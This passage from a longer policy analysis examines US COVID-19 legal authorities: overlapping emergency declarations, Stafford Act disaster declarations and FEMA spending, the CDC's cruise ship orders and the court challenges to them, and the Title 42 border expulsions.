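The case that layering caused confusion is stronger. Azar made three separate findings of a "public health emergency", under section 319, section 564 and the PREP Act, and even specialists mixed up the new measures. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, wrongly reported that the emergency declared on January 31 had justified the emergency use of tests. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's alert *United States declares public health emergency in response to spread of coronavirus* (2020) listed Azar's declaration as taking effect at 5 p.m. on February 2, which was when the entry ban began.

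Congress made the problem worse by tying the duration of other programs to the emergency. A law of March 18 required private health plans to cover COVID-19 tests without charge during the emergency period. To find out how long this requirement would last, a patient had to follow a reference from the insurance provision to the telehealth exception in section 1135, and from there to Azar's determination. Lee and colleagues suggest that anyone referring to a public health emergency should ideally cite the specific authority. Giving the findings different names would be simpler and would not weaken any of the limits.

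Those limits are the main argument for keeping the declarations separate. Section 319's loose trigger is tolerable because the declaration authorizes little by itself. If the same declaration also suspended patient protections and gave companies immunity, Congress would have good reason to demand a stricter trigger, and Azar might not have been able to act in January.

Requiring two signatures is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the president appoints the health secretary and can fire them. The requirement is more useful for ending waivers than for preventing them, since either official can end the waivers by ending one declaration. The narrow scope of each law restrains officials more than the second signature does. All five declarations together did not give Trump or Azar the power to close a school or a restaurant.

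However, separate declarations can limit only the powers that depend on them. The CDC's quarantine authority, the strongest federal health power over individuals in those weeks, did not require any declaration.

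## Disaster declarations for all fifty states, 2020–2023

Trump declared an emergency under the Stafford Act on March 13, 2020. Within six weeks, he had also approved a major disaster declaration for every state, which makes more aid available.

### Two kinds of declaration

| | Emergency (section 501) | Major disaster (section 401) |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Usually a governor or tribal leader; the president alone if the responsibility is primarily federal | A governor or tribal leader |
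| Trigger | "Any occasion or instance" in which the president decides that states need federal help to protect lives, property or public health | A natural catastrophe, or any fire, flood or explosion, that the president considers severe enough |
| Spending limit | $5 million, which the president can exceed | None |
| Aid the president can authorize | Emergency work and some help for households | The same, plus rebuilding, crisis counseling, unemployment and legal aid, food benefits, and projects to reduce future damage |

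A governor who wants a major disaster declaration must certify that the event has overwhelmed the state and its local governments, according to *Stafford Act*, a FEMA training page. FEMA then makes a recommendation and the president decides. He can refuse even if the event fits the definition of a major disaster, and the Stafford Act bars courts from reviewing his decision. A governor who is refused can only appeal to the president.

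The president can exceed the $5 million spending limit on an emergency only if he finds that people need continued help immediately, the danger is continuing, and nobody else will provide the help in time. He must also report to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Stafford Act Declarations for COVID-19 FAQ* suggests that the limit applied separately to each of the 57 emergency declarations of March 13. Even on that reading, FEMA could have spent only $285 million nationwide before Trump had to make those findings.

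### Whether a disease is a "natural catastrophe"

The definition of a major disaster gives 13 examples of natural catastrophes, from hurricanes to drought, but does not mention disease. An earlier law, the Disaster Relief Act of 1974, had ended its list with "other catastrophe". Presidents used it almost entirely for damage connected with natural events, but in 1980 Jimmy Carter had FEMA house refugees from Cuba, apparently under that law, and FEMA helped move families away from the toxic waste at Love Canal in New York. Members of Congress complained that aid for man-made problems was straining programs designed for natural ones. In 1988 Congress limited major disasters to "natural" catastrophes, except for fires, floods and explosions, which count whatever their cause.

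*Would an Influenza Pandemic Qualify as a Major Disaster* (Liu 2008) concluded that Congress had not considered pandemics when it made this change, and that the law could reasonably be read to include or exclude them. A flu virus can develop and spread without anyone intending it, and the word "including" before the examples suggests that the list is not exhaustive. But lawyers often interpret a general phrase by the examples that accompany it, and these are all geological or weather events, most of which can destroy property. Congress also left epidemics off the list even though it knew about them, having passed quarantine laws in the age of cholera and yellow fever.

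Federal officials disagreed with one another too. In a 2005 exercise that simulated a plague attack, FEMA treated biological disasters as ineligible for a major disaster declaration. The following year the White House's Homeland Security Council wrote that the president could declare one for pandemic flu. Senator Susan Collins of Maine introduced a bill in 2006 that would have added infectious disease outbreaks to the definition of a major disaster, but Congress did not pass it.

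Past practice supported the narrow reading. The Congressional Research Service's *Stafford Act Assistance for Public Health Incidents* (2021) lists emergency declarations for West Nile virus in New York and New Jersey in 2000, a chemical spill in West Virginia in 2014, and contaminated water in Flint, Michigan, in 2016. But before COVID-19, no president had declared a major disaster for a public health incident under the 1988 definition. The 1957 flu pandemic, which killed almost 70,000 Americans, led to no disaster declaration of any kind.

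When New York made its request in March 2020, Legal Planet's *Is a Pandemic a Major Disaster?* (2020) argued that a pandemic probably did not fit the definition of a major disaster. The post recommended that Trump ask Congress for the authority, and for money so that FEMA could still handle ordinary disasters. It also predicted that he could act without asking, since courts defer to presidents in emergencies and it was hard to see who would have standing to sue.

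### Every state in five weeks

New York requested a major disaster declaration on March 17, 2020, and Trump approved it on March 20. By April 22 he had approved requests from all fifty states, the District of Columbia and five territories. Declarations for three tribes later brought the total to 59. These were the first major disaster declarations for an infectious disease.

At first, the disaster declarations added little to the aid that states could already get. All of them authorized emergency protective measures, which the March 13 emergency already covered. By April 22, only ten states had anything more, and all ten had only crisis counseling in addition.

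The bigger advantage was probably access to money. FEMA pays for both kinds of declaration from the Disaster Relief Fund, but Congress reserves most of the fund for major disasters. At the beginning of March 2020 the fund held about $42.6 billion, but only about $600 million was potentially available for emergencies. In late March the CARES Act, a large relief law, added $45 billion, including $25 billion for major disasters and $15 billion for either kind of declaration.

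### What FEMA paid for

Emergency protective measures included coronavirus tests, protective equipment, temporary hospitals, food distribution, hotel rooms for people who needed to isolate, National Guard deployments and, later, vaccination. State and local governments and some nonprofits usually paid first, then applied to FEMA, which reimbursed 75 percent. Businesses could not apply, though a state could hire a for-profit hospital and claim the cost. FEMA could not pay for anything that an insurer or another federal agency had covered, so it had to check medical claims for double payment.

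President Joe Biden raised the federal share to 100 percent soon after taking office in January 2021. As Lee and colleagues explain, the new rate applied retroactively to January 20, 2020, for most kinds of work, and was originally set to end in September 2021.

The most inventive use of the declarations was a wage benefit. On August 8, 2020, Trump authorized up to $44 billion from the Disaster Relief Fund for extra payments to people receiving unemployment insurance. The Stafford Act's own unemployment program covers only people who do not qualify for regular benefits. Trump relied instead on a clause for "other needs", which FEMA normally uses for expenses such as damaged belongings, medical bills and funerals. He set the program to stop if the fund's balance fell to $25 billion, and states had ended the payments by September 6 because the money was running low. Only South Dakota and American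 Samoa did not take part.

This program accounted for roughly $42 billion of the $47.5 billion that FEMA committed to COVID-19 from the Disaster Relief Fund in fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disaster Relief Fund State of Play* (2026). Trump had used the declarations to create a national benefit without a new law.

In laws enacted in December 2020 and March 2021, Congress required FEMA to reimburse funeral costs for COVID-19 deaths, entirely at federal expense. FEMA began taking applications in April 2021.

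The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, added up the costs. By March 2024 FEMA had committed $125.3 billion and paid out $103.6 billion of it, according to GAO's *FEMA’s COVID-19 Assistance* (2024). The commitments included:

- $77.1 billion to governments and nonprofits, mainly for protective measures
- $36.5 billion for lost wages
- $3.5 billion for funerals
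- $6.1 billion for work that FEMA assigned to other federal agencies

COVID-19 cost the fund more than any of the five costliest hurricanes. New York, Texas and California each accounted for $17 billion to $20 billion of the commitments, while Florida, which has more people than New York, accounted for $4.6 billion. The Congressional Research Service's yearly figures add up to about $138 billion through September 2025.

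### What the request requirement checked

In an ordinary disaster, a governor who requests federal aid has to claim that the state cannot cope, and FEMA can compare that claim with the damage. The request therefore helps to direct aid to the places that need it. In March 2020, however, Trump had invited every governor to apply, and any of them could plausibly say that the pandemic was too much for one state. FEMA had no physical damage to inspect, and approvals came within days.

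Governors wanted the money and Congress was adding to the fund, so neither had much reason to object, and judges could not review the declarations. A doubtful reading of "natural catastrophe" therefore became established practice without a court ruling or a vote to change the definition. Congress arguably endorsed that reading afterwards by tying funeral aid to the same declarations.

The requirement did let governors stay out, since Trump could not impose a major disaster declaration on an unwilling state. That freedom matters little when a declaration brings mostly money, but it would matter far more if a declaration let federal officials close businesses or confine people.

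Having to pay 25 percent of the cost probably restrained states more than having to make a request. FEMA officials told GAO that applications surged after January 2021, when the federal share rose to 100 percent. Officials in one state said they had not applied until then, by which time they had used up other funding. Full reimbursement was easy to defend for vaccination, because a state that held back on vaccinating to save its quarter of the cost would have endangered its neighbors as well. But it also gave states less reason to economize.

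A request also does not protect a state from a president who is reluctant to help. Brown (2026) reports in *FEMA’s future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain* that the second Trump administration's approach to disaster declarations has left states unsure what support to expect.

### Strain on the disaster fund

FEMA first estimated that COVID-19 would cost it $17.6 billion. It raised the estimate to $63.8 billion after six months and $122 billion after a year, and by March 2024 it expected to spend $171.6 billion. The agency had no damage surveys to work from and did not know what states were spending until their claims arrived. Policy changes also made forecasting harder. For fiscal year 2021, when the federal share of costs rose, FEMA forecast $7.7 billion in new COVID-19 commitments but committed $34.5 billion.

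Pandemic spending contributed to delays in work on other disasters. In August 2023, with the Disaster Relief Fund down to $3.4 billion, FEMA paused new spending that was not essential to saving or sustaining lives. This pushed about $8 billion of rebuilding and prevention work into the next fiscal year. A similar pause in August 2024 delayed about $9.5 billion. COVID-19 accounted for $14 billion of the $37 billion that FEMA committed to major disasters in fiscal year 2023, and without it the first pause would probably have been unnecessary. FEMA had also imposed such pauses in many years before 2020, so the pandemic was not the only cause.

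In fiscal year 2025, FEMA put off $10.9 billion in COVID-19 commitments until the following year. In E&E News' *FEMA canceled $11B in disaster payments to states*, a former senior official said that FEMA's disaster fund would keep facing deficits "until all the Covid bills are paid" and that Congress should pay them off separately.

### Improper payments

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, reviewed the spending repeatedly. HSToday's *FEMA COVID-19 Pandemic Response Allowed More Than $13 Billion in Improper Payments* reports that a 2026 overview of 14 of those reviews concluded that more than $13.5 billion had gone to ineligible recipients or to costs that were not allowed or not properly documented. That is about a tenth of what FEMA had committed. Investigators also uncovered large, organized fraud schemes, and their COVID-19 cases had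 led to 303 convictions by April 2026.

Not all of the $13.5 billion was wasted. The total probably includes $8.1 billion from an earlier audit that Frank (2025), in *Audit says FEMA mismanaged $9.6B in Covid payments to states*, describes as costs whose eligibility FEMA had not yet determined. Much of that money may have paid for legitimate work. The same audit found that FEMA had also committed $1.5 billion more than it needed to, which it could have used for other disasters. HSToday reported that the inspector general blamed the extraordinary workload and FEMA's failure to follow its own funding rules.

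FEMA told its staff to reimburse almost any funeral expense that a family could document, a looser standard than it used in other disasters. The inspector general found ineligible expenses in 59 percent of 166 approved applications, including one that covered a limousine and a horse and carriage, according to Roll Call (2022). The inspector general did not estimate how much FEMA had overspent.

GAO recommended that FEMA record what it had learned about estimating the cost of catastrophes. The Department of Homeland Security refused, partly because FEMA's leaders did not expect to have to provide this kind of aid again. This is a poor reason, since the same argument would have ruled out preparing for COVID-19.

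### Closing the incident period

Stafford Act declarations have no expiry date, so in practice they end when FEMA closes the incident period, the span in which costs qualify for aid. For COVID-19, that period ran from January 20, 2020, to May 11, 2023. Governments and nonprofits generally had until November 7, 2023, to apply for costs from that period. Funeral aid covered expenses through September 30, 2025.

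Closing the period stopped new costs from qualifying but left FEMA with a long backlog of claims. In March 2024 it was still reviewing about 7,200 projects and expected to finish by August 10, 2026. In April 2026 it approved more than $657 million for backlogged COVID-19 claims, according to a FEMA bulletin (2026). It did not finish on time. On September 30, 2026, the Kentucky Office of the Governor's *$21.9 Million in Federal FEMA Reimbursements Secured* (2026) announced $4.7 million for a hospital in Bowling Green, under the declaration Trump had approved for the state in spring 2020.

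## The order that stopped cruise ships, 2020–2022

The Stafford Act declarations brought states money but did not let anyone close a business. On March 14, 2020, the day after Trump signed the first of them, the CDC shut down the cruise industry under a different law, section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, by ordering cruise ships in U.S. waters to stop taking on passengers. No ship covered by the order carried paying passengers from a U.S. port again until June 26, 2021.

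### What section 361 requires

Section 361(a) has two sentences, and the later court dispute was mostly about how they relate to each other. The first lets the health secretary make the disease-control regulations that "in his judgment are necessary". The second lists what officials may do to carry out those regulations: inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination, destruction of infected animals or articles, "and other measures".

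The regulations give specific powers to the CDC's director. Three of them mattered for cruise ships, as Misrahi (2023), a government lawyer for the CDC, explains in *All Hands on Deck*:

- The director can detain or disinfect an arriving ship on a reasonable belief that it is or may be infected.
- The director can act against the spread of disease between states after finding that state and local measures are not enough.
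- The director can grant an arriving ship "controlled free pratique", which is permission to enter a port and operate there under stated conditions.

The director made the first two findings in the CDC's *No Sail Order and Suspension of Further Embarkation* (2020). Since section 361 needs no emergency declaration, the order could mention the section 319 determination and Trump's national emergency only as background. But starting with the CDC's *Modification and Extension of No Sail Order and Other Measures* (2020), each extension would lapse if the section 319 emergency ended. (The order expelling migrants at the border, which the CDC issued the same month, relied on the neighboring section 362.)

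Before 2020, the CDC rarely issued no-sail orders, and each applied to a single ship that had failed an inspection. It had issued the last one in 2001.

### The evidence from the ships

In February 2020 the Diamond Princess, held at Yokohama, Japan, had the largest cluster of COVID-19 cases outside China. More than 700 passengers and crew tested positive within three weeks of the first case, and at least six people died. About half of the infected passengers reported no symptoms when diagnosed. The CDC later cited an estimate that each infected person on the ship had passed the virus to about 15 others before control measures began.

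After a second outbreak, on the Grand Princess off California, federal agencies took about 2,000 passengers off at Oakland and housed them in quarantine or isolation, many on military bases. Officials had to arrange food, laundry, medical care and legal hearings for the people they confined. Misrahi says this experience strongly influenced the decision to stop the whole industry, because the government could not keep repeating the operation as the pandemic grew.

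In March 2020, there was a strong case for stopping cruise ships without waiting for an outbreak on each one. Infected passengers without symptoms could board and later fly home to dozens of states, so acting only after a ship failed an inspection would have been too late.

By autumn the CDC had more data, but they are harder to interpret. The CDC's *No Sail Order and Suspension of Further Embarkation; Third Modification and Extension* (2020) counted 3,689 cases and 41 deaths on cruise ships between March 1 and September 28, with outbreaks on about 82 percent of the 124 ships in U.S. jurisdiction. Because testing on board was limited, the case count includes people who had COVID-like symptoms but no positive test. Ships reported 6,088 laboratory tests of crew after April 13, and 294 were positive. The virus was therefore still spreading on ships without passengers, though many of the 3,689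 cases probably dated from the first weeks. The CDC judged what might happen if passengers returned partly from outbreaks on foreign ships that had resumed sailing with fewer people on board.

### Why the ships stopped quickly

On March 13, the Cruise Lines International Association, whose members included the largest cruise lines and made up about 95 percent of the industry, announced a 30-day pause in cruises. The CDC issued its order the next day. The order covered ships that could carry at least 250 people on overnight trips, but it exempted any ship that paused voluntarily, so at first it bound only the companies that had not paused on their own.

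CLIA also acted before the CDC on the later extensions. In June it extended its pause to September 15, and in July the CDC extended its order to September 30. In August CLIA extended its pause again, to October 31, and the CDC adopted the same date at the end of September. By then the order applied whether or not a company had paused voluntarily.

The industry was also easy to supervise. Seven operators ran about 95 percent of the ships that the April extension covered. Cruise ships are hard to hide and need a port to take on passengers, where the Coast Guard could enforce the order. The companies also had a commercial reason to cooperate, since they feared that a large outbreak on one ship could ruin the restart for all of them.

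In April, after new voyages had stopped, the CDC estimated that about 80,000 crew members were still aboard 95 ships in or near U.S. waters. It now required operators to submit plans for monitoring crew, isolating the sick and getting people to hospital without relying on government help. It also barred them from sending crew home on commercial flights. By late September about 9,000 crew members had gone home under these rules, and many ships had left U.S. waters.

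Cruise lines followed the ban on passengers more fully than they followed the detailed rules. The CDC notified Holland America, Norwegian and Disney of possible violations, and it received reports of cruise lines holding social gatherings for crew and keeping bars open. When it checked 11 ships after mid-July, it found operators following their plans.

### A restart in four phases

The first No Sail Order was meant to give the industry and health officials time to write a safety plan, but it did not specify what a company had to do to carry passengers again. The April extension set conditions for managing crew, but companies that met them all still could not carry passengers.

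The CDC first set out exit conditions, meaning requirements that let a company resume business once it meets them, in its *Framework for Conditional Sailing and Initial Phase COVID-19 Testing Requirements* (2020) of October 30. It had considered simply extending the ban, but a ban would have treated careful and careless operators alike. This Conditional Sailing Order had four phases:

1. The operator tests all crew and installs equipment for testing people on board.
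2. It arranges medical care, quarantine housing and port access on shore, then runs a simulated voyage with volunteer passengers to test its precautions.
3. It applies to the CDC for a Conditional Sailing Certificate, attesting under threat of criminal penalties that it can manage an outbreak.
4. It carries paying passengers under restrictions, including a seven-day limit on each voyage and a duty to cancel the voyage if cases reach a set threshold.

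The idea of phases and simulated voyages came partly from an expert panel that Royal Caribbean and Norwegian had set up. The CDC intended each company to advance at its own pace, but it had not yet written the instructions for the later phases. It expected operators to finish testing their crews by December 29, 2020, but it didn't publish instructions for the shore agreements until April 2, 2021, or for simulated voyages and certificates until May 5. In the meantime, even the best-prepared company could not get past the second phase.

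Misrahi attributes the gap to shortages of testing equipment, the change of administration in January, and the time it took to consult other agencies and local partners. Some delay was unavoidable because operators were still testing crews and buying machines. But the CDC could have shortened the delay by drafting the later instructions while companies worked on the first phase.

Vaccines also changed which rules made sense. No vaccine had been authorized when the CDC wrote the order. In April 2021, CLIA complained that the new instructions were "largely unworkable" and aimed at zero risk. Later that month, the CDC promised to answer certificate applications within five business days. It also let operators qualify to sail sooner, without a simulated voyage, if 98 percent of crew and 95 percent of passengers were vaccinated. It soon lowered the crew threshold to 95 percent.

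Once the instructions existed, a ship could return to service quickly. Royal Caribbean's Freedom of the Seas sailed from Miami on a simulated voyage on June 20, received its certificate on June 28, and took paying passengers on July 2. During the simulation, inspectors found staff who did not know how to use the testing equipment, and passengers with positive tests standing near others whom staff had cleared to board. The first ship to carry paying passengers was the Celebrity Edge, which left Port Everglades on June 26 with nearly everyone aboard vaccinated.

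By July 5, the CDC had given certificates to 12 of the 65 ships then under the order, according to a declaration attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Time-Sensitive Motion for Stay Pending Appeal and Administrative Stay* (2021). By October 21, the agency had approved 53 applications.

### What the shutdown cost

Much of the public evidence about losses comes from Florida, which sued the CDC on April 8, 2021. In 2019, passengers and crew had boarded or left cruise ships in the state more than 13 million times. Florida estimated that a continued closure would cost it about $82 million a year in sales tax. It had paid about $20 million in unemployment benefits to former cruise workers since the pandemic began, compared with less than $500,000 in a normal year. The CDC accepted both figures. Florida's ports had lost hundreds of millions of dollars, though not all from cruises.

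These figures leave out the cruise lines' own lost revenue. They also measure the effect of having no cruises, which is larger than the effect of the CDC's orders. Companies had voluntarily stopped sailing through October 2020, and some had canceled trips into December. Canada had closed its waters to cruise ships, and many customers would have stayed home anyway. The orders probably cost the most in spring 2021, when vaccines were spreading, companies wanted to sail and the instructions were late.

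Florida also made the restart harder. A state law that took effect on July 1, 2021, barred businesses from requiring proof of vaccination, with fines of up to $5,000 per violation. At least one cruise line dropped its plan for fully vaccinated trips and ran a simulated voyage instead. Norwegian sued in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, telling the court in July 2021 that the state's law, not the CDC, was the main obstacle to its return. It won a preliminary injunction that August in *Norwegian Cruise Line Holdings Ltd et al v. Rivkees, M.D* (2021), but an appeals court sided with Florida the following year.

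### Whether the CDC had the power

Florida challenged only the Conditional Sailing Order, since the No Sail Order had expired five months before the state sued. On June 18, 2021, in *State of Florida v. Becerra*, Judge Steven Merryday of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled that the state would probably win and blocked the CDC from enforcing the order on ships using Florida ports.

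The CDC read the words "other measures" and "in his judgment" as leaving the choice of methods to health officials. Other parts of section 361 let officials detain people, a more drastic step than putting conditions on a ship. Merryday thought this reading put almost no limit on officials' power. If they could do anything they judged necessary, Congress would have had no reason to list fumigation and pest extermination. He concluded that "other measures" must resemble those on the list, and that Congress would have spoken more clearly if it had meant to let an agency close a multibillion-dollar industry.

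Merryday also counted the history of ship detentions against the CDC. He found that federal officials had usually detained ships only for a disease's incubation period, typically 5 to 20 days, and had never held back a whole fleet for 15 months. The government replied that it had detained nobody, because ships were free to leave U.S. waters and the order only set conditions for using American ports. That is a fair legal distinction, but it would have made little practical difference to a company that sold cruises from Miami.

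The government's best argument was that these ships came from abroad. Every cruise ship operating from Florida under the order flew a foreign flag and stopped at a foreign port on each voyage, and controlling disease at the border has long been a federal job. States were also poorly placed to do it. Florida's health department apparently had no COVID-19 rules for cruise ships, and the state's own ports had asked the CDC for guidance.

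Congress had arguably approved the order too. In May 2021 it exempted certain Alaska cruises from a rule requiring a stop in a foreign port, but only if the ship held a Conditional Sailing Certificate. Merryday thought Congress had used the certificate only to identify the ships. Misrahi objects that the law already named the ships, so mentioning the certificate would have been pointless unless Congress accepted the CDC's power to issue it.

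Some of Merryday's criticisms rested on mistakes about the order. He wrote that operators had to build laboratories on board, but they only needed a testing machine about the size of a desktop printer. He also thought they had to rebuild their ventilation systems, when they only had to keep them working. These errors weaken his account of the burden on operators, but his reading of the statute does not depend on them.

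In August 2021, the Supreme Court blocked a CDC ban on evictions that also relied on section 361. The Court said the measures listed in the section illustrate what it allows, and that those measures directly identify, isolate or destroy disease. Testing passengers and isolating the sick fit that description much better than stopping evictions does, but a months-long ban on healthy ships is harder to fit. Whether section 361 authorized the cruise order remains unsettled, because neither Merryday nor the appeals court issued a final ruling on it.

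### From mandatory to voluntary

The Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals suspended Merryday's injunction on July 17, 2021, then reinstated it on July 23 without explaining why. From then on, the order was only a recommendation for ships using Florida ports.

All the cruise lines operating in Florida told the CDC within three days that they would keep following the order. The CDC had said it would mark any ship that opted out as "gray" on its website, meaning it could not confirm the ship's precautions. Florida called this coercion and asked Judge Merryday to hold the CDC in contempt, but he put off a decision because no violation had yet occurred. The companies had other reasons to keep complying, since they had already paid for most of the preparations and the more contagious Delta variant was spreading.

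In October the CDC extended the mandatory order outside Florida until January 15, 2022, after which the program became voluntary everywhere. The two sides then dropped the case. By February 18, all the major lines had joined, with 110 ships. The CDC ended the program on July 18, 2022, saying operators now had the tools to manage the virus themselves.

Several proposals would give the CDC clearer authority. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine recommended that Congress add travel restrictions and mask requirements to the list in section 361. For some of the broadest orders, the health secretary would first have to find that a public health emergency exists and that narrower measures and state rules would not be enough. Misrahi suggests borrowing from the Transportation Security Administration, which can issue emergency directives without notice. Those directives lapse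 after 90 days unless a board of senior officials from other departments ratifies them. Under that rule, the board would have had to review the Conditional Sailing Order in January 2021, while cruise lines were still waiting for the CDC's instructions.

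## Expulsions at the border under a health law, 2020–2023

On March 20, 2020, six days after stopping the cruise ships, the CDC suspended the entry of most people who reached the Mexican or Canadian land border without valid travel documents. It relied on section 362 of the Public Health Service Act. Over the next three years, border agents used the order and its successors to expel people nearly three million times, usually without asking whether they feared persecution. The policy became known as Title 42, after the part of the U.S. Code that contains the act.

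### A quarantine power from 1893

Congress wrote the first version of section 362 in February 1893, after ships had brought cholera from Europe to New York harbor. It let the president prohibit "the introduction of persons and property" from a country with an epidemic if the danger remained serious despite quarantine. In 1929 Herbert Hoover used it to restrict passenger traffic from China and the Philippines during a meningitis outbreak, apparently the only time before 2020 that a president applied it to people.

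When Congress moved the power into the Public Health Service Act in 1944, it dropped the words about quarantine. Officials must now find that a communicable disease in a foreign country creates a "serious danger" of its introduction into the United States, and that the arrival of people or goods from that country increases the danger so much that public health requires a suspension. The provision does not mention asylum or expulsion. A suspension can last as long as officials consider necessary, and it does not depend on a section 319 determination.

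The 1944 text's one safeguard is that the president must approve the regulations. But a later executive order, reproduced in the U.S. Code, gave that role to the health secretary, who therefore approves the department's own rules.

### From keeping people out to sending them back

Under ordinary immigration law, anyone on U.S. soil can apply for asylum, even after crossing the border illegally. Before quickly deporting a new arrival who expresses a fear of return, agents must refer the person for an interview. Other laws forbid sending people to countries where they would probably face persecution or torture, and a 2008 law gives extra protection to children who arrive alone. According to *The Afterlife of Title 42* (2025), the Trump administration hoped to suppress these protections by using section 362.

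Until March 2020, the CDC's regulations under section 362 covered only goods. The CDC's interim rule, *Control of Communicable Diseases; Foreign Quarantine* (2020), extended them to people and took effect without prior public comment. Its most important clause defined "introduction" to include the movement of people who had already crossed the border and were heading into the interior, so quickly moving them back out counted as preventing their introduction. Under the rule, the danger of introducing a disease could exist even if the disease was already spreading in the United States.

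The CDC then issued an order under the new rule and asked the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to carry it out. Section 365 of the same act requires customs officers to help enforce quarantine rules. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the DHS agency that polices the border, maintained that its agents were not acting under immigration law when they expelled people and so did not have to follow immigration procedures, according to Just Security's *Coronavirus Border Expulsions*. Leaked guidance instructed agents to refer people for screening only if, without being asked, those people made a believable claim that they feared torture. In the first weeks, the government expelled more than 20,000 people and granted refuge to two, according to a Washington Post report cited in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *COVID-19 CDC order authorizes Border Patrol expulsion of all persons*.

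### The health case for the order

The government justified the expulsions by citing crowding in Border Patrol stations. In the CDC's *Notice of Order Under Sections 362 and 365* (2020), director Robert Redfield wrote that migrants without papers whom agents caught between official crossings spent an average of 78 hours in a station. Only 46 of the 136 stations offered any medical care. COVID-19 test results took three or four days, and few stations had anywhere to isolate the sick. An outbreak could infect agents and fill small hospitals near the border, where beds were already scarce.

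These problems were real in March 2020, but the evidence that they required expulsions was weaker. Redfield relied on information from DHS and on a federal health officer's two-day visit to one border crossing in El Paso. CBP had chosen the crossing, which had not yet had a suspected case. Redfield also cited 424 confirmed infections in Canada, slightly fewer per person than in the United States at the time.

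The exemptions also only partly fit the crowding argument. The order did not apply to U.S. citizens, permanent residents or people with valid travel documents. The CDC correctly reasoned that these travelers would not spend days in a holding cell. But people seeking asylum were in the cells because of how DHS processed them. DHS could, for instance, have released more of them quickly to relatives. Redfield rejected supervised release because many migrants might have no home in the United States where they could isolate and the CDC lacked the staff to monitor them.

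### Pressure on the CDC

The CDC's quarantine experts did not want the order. WHYY's *VP Pence ordered borders closed after CDC experts refused*, an Associated Press investigation, traced the idea to Stephen Miller, Trump's immigration adviser. Martin Cetron, who ran the CDC's migration and quarantine division, declined to support the order in early March because he saw no strong public health basis for it. Lawyers from HHS and CBP then pressed the agency's leaders. When its scientists still resisted, Vice President Mike Pence and Chad Wolf, the acting homeland security secretary, called to demand that the CDC act quickly. An HHS lawyer drafted the order, and CDC director Robert Redfield signed it.

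The Associated Press relied partly on unnamed sources, but two senior officials later supported the main points on the record. According to Texas Public Radio (2021), Anne Schuchat, the CDC's former second-in-command, testified that Cetron had refused to sign the order because the facts did not justify it and because the CDC is supposed to use the least restrictive means possible. Cetron told the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that the proposal came from outside the CDC. In remarks quoted by LexisNexis (2022), he called it a "wholesale border closure" that "risked the misuse of a public health authority".

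Democrats ran the subcommittee, and neither official could know everyone's motives. But even before the pandemic, Miller had been looking for a disease that would justify closing the border. The New York Times reported that he had raised the idea in 2019 in response to mumps in detention centers.

The best evidence on the other side is that Joe Biden, who had campaigned against Trump's border policies, kept the order for more than a year before his administration tried to end it. His homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, called it "a public health authority and not an immigration policy", according to Roll Call's *Top CDC official says Title 42 border policy came from outside* (2022). The CDC renewed it under a new director in August 2021, when the Delta variant was spreading. But Biden's officials also had immigration reasons to keep it, because border crossings were rising and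 they had no other way to turn back so many people so fast. In November 2021 the administration reopened the land borders to vaccinated tourists but did not let asylum seekers qualify the same way, which made the policy hard to explain as disease control.

### Nearly three million expulsions

CBP counts expulsions by fiscal year, which begins in October.

| Fiscal year | Expulsions (rounded) |
|---|---|
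| 2020, from March 21 | 207,000 |
| 2021 | 1,071,000 |
| 2022 | 1,104,000 |
| 2023, to May 11 | More than 500,000 |

The figures count expulsions, so many migrants appear in them several times. An expulsion created no formal deportation record and rarely led to prosecution, so people who failed to cross risked little by trying again. Among people the Border Patrol caught, the share caught more than once in a year rose from 7 percent in fiscal year 2019 to 27 percent in 2021. The policy was meant to reduce contact between migrants and agents, but it led some migrants to encounter agents repeatedly.

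Agents expelled about 60 percent of the people they encountered at the southwest border in fiscal year 2021 and fewer than half in fiscal year 2022, though the order allowed them to expel more. The main constraint was finding a country that would take people, which had little to do with who was likely to be infected. Mexico generally accepted its own citizens and people from Guatemala, Honduras and El Salvador. Most Venezuelans, Cubans and Nicaraguans went through ordinary immigration procedures instead, until Mexico agreed to take Venezuelans in October 2022 and Cubans, Nicaraguans and Haitians in January 2023.

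Supervisors could also make exceptions for humanitarian or other reasons. In spring 2022 CBP used this power to let in about 20,000 Ukrainians who had come to the Mexican border after Russia's invasion. Children traveling alone were not exempt at first, and agents expelled more than 10,000 of them before a court intervened in November 2020. The Biden administration did not resume those expulsions, but it continued to expel single adults and some families.

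The policy mostly harmed people sent back to Mexican border cities. By December 2022, the advocacy group Human Rights First had counted more than 13,000 reports of kidnapping, rape and other violent attacks on migrants whom the United States had expelled or blocked during Biden's presidency. Nobody has produced a comparable estimate of the infections that the expulsions prevented.

### What the courts made of "introduction"

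In January 2021, a group of migrant families filed a lawsuit in Washington, D.C., that became *Huisha-Huisha v. Mayorkas*. That September, Judge Emmet Sullivan ruled that section 362 probably did not allow expulsions at all and gave the government two weeks to stop expelling families, as the Associated Press' *Court halts use of health order to expel migrant families* reported. An appeals court suspended his ruling before it took effect.

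The appeals court decided the government's appeal on March 4, 2022, and largely accepted the CDC's reading of the law. It held that the government could probably bar people from entering during a health emergency, expel those who entered anyway, and refuse to consider them for asylum. But the government could not send families to places where they were likely to be persecuted or tortured, because the power to keep people out did not cancel separate laws about where officials may send them.

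The judges were less persuaded by the health argument. They noted that no CDC official had submitted evidence that the order worked, and said the order resembled "a relic from an era with no vaccines, scarce testing, few therapeutics". They still left most of it in place because the families had not yet asked them to decide whether the policy was reasonable.

### How the states kept the order in force

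On April 1, 2022, the CDC announced that the order would end on May 23 because vaccines, treatments and falling case numbers had made it unnecessary. The order stayed in force for almost a year after that date, and CBP recorded roughly 800,000 more expulsions during that time.

1. Arizona, Louisiana and Missouri sued in Louisiana within two days of the announcement, and more than 20 states eventually joined. To bring the case, they had to show that ending the order would harm them. They pointed to the cost of schooling, medical care and policing for additional migrants, not to infections. Days earlier, the same three states had joined a lawsuit to end the CDC's mask rule for planes and trains.

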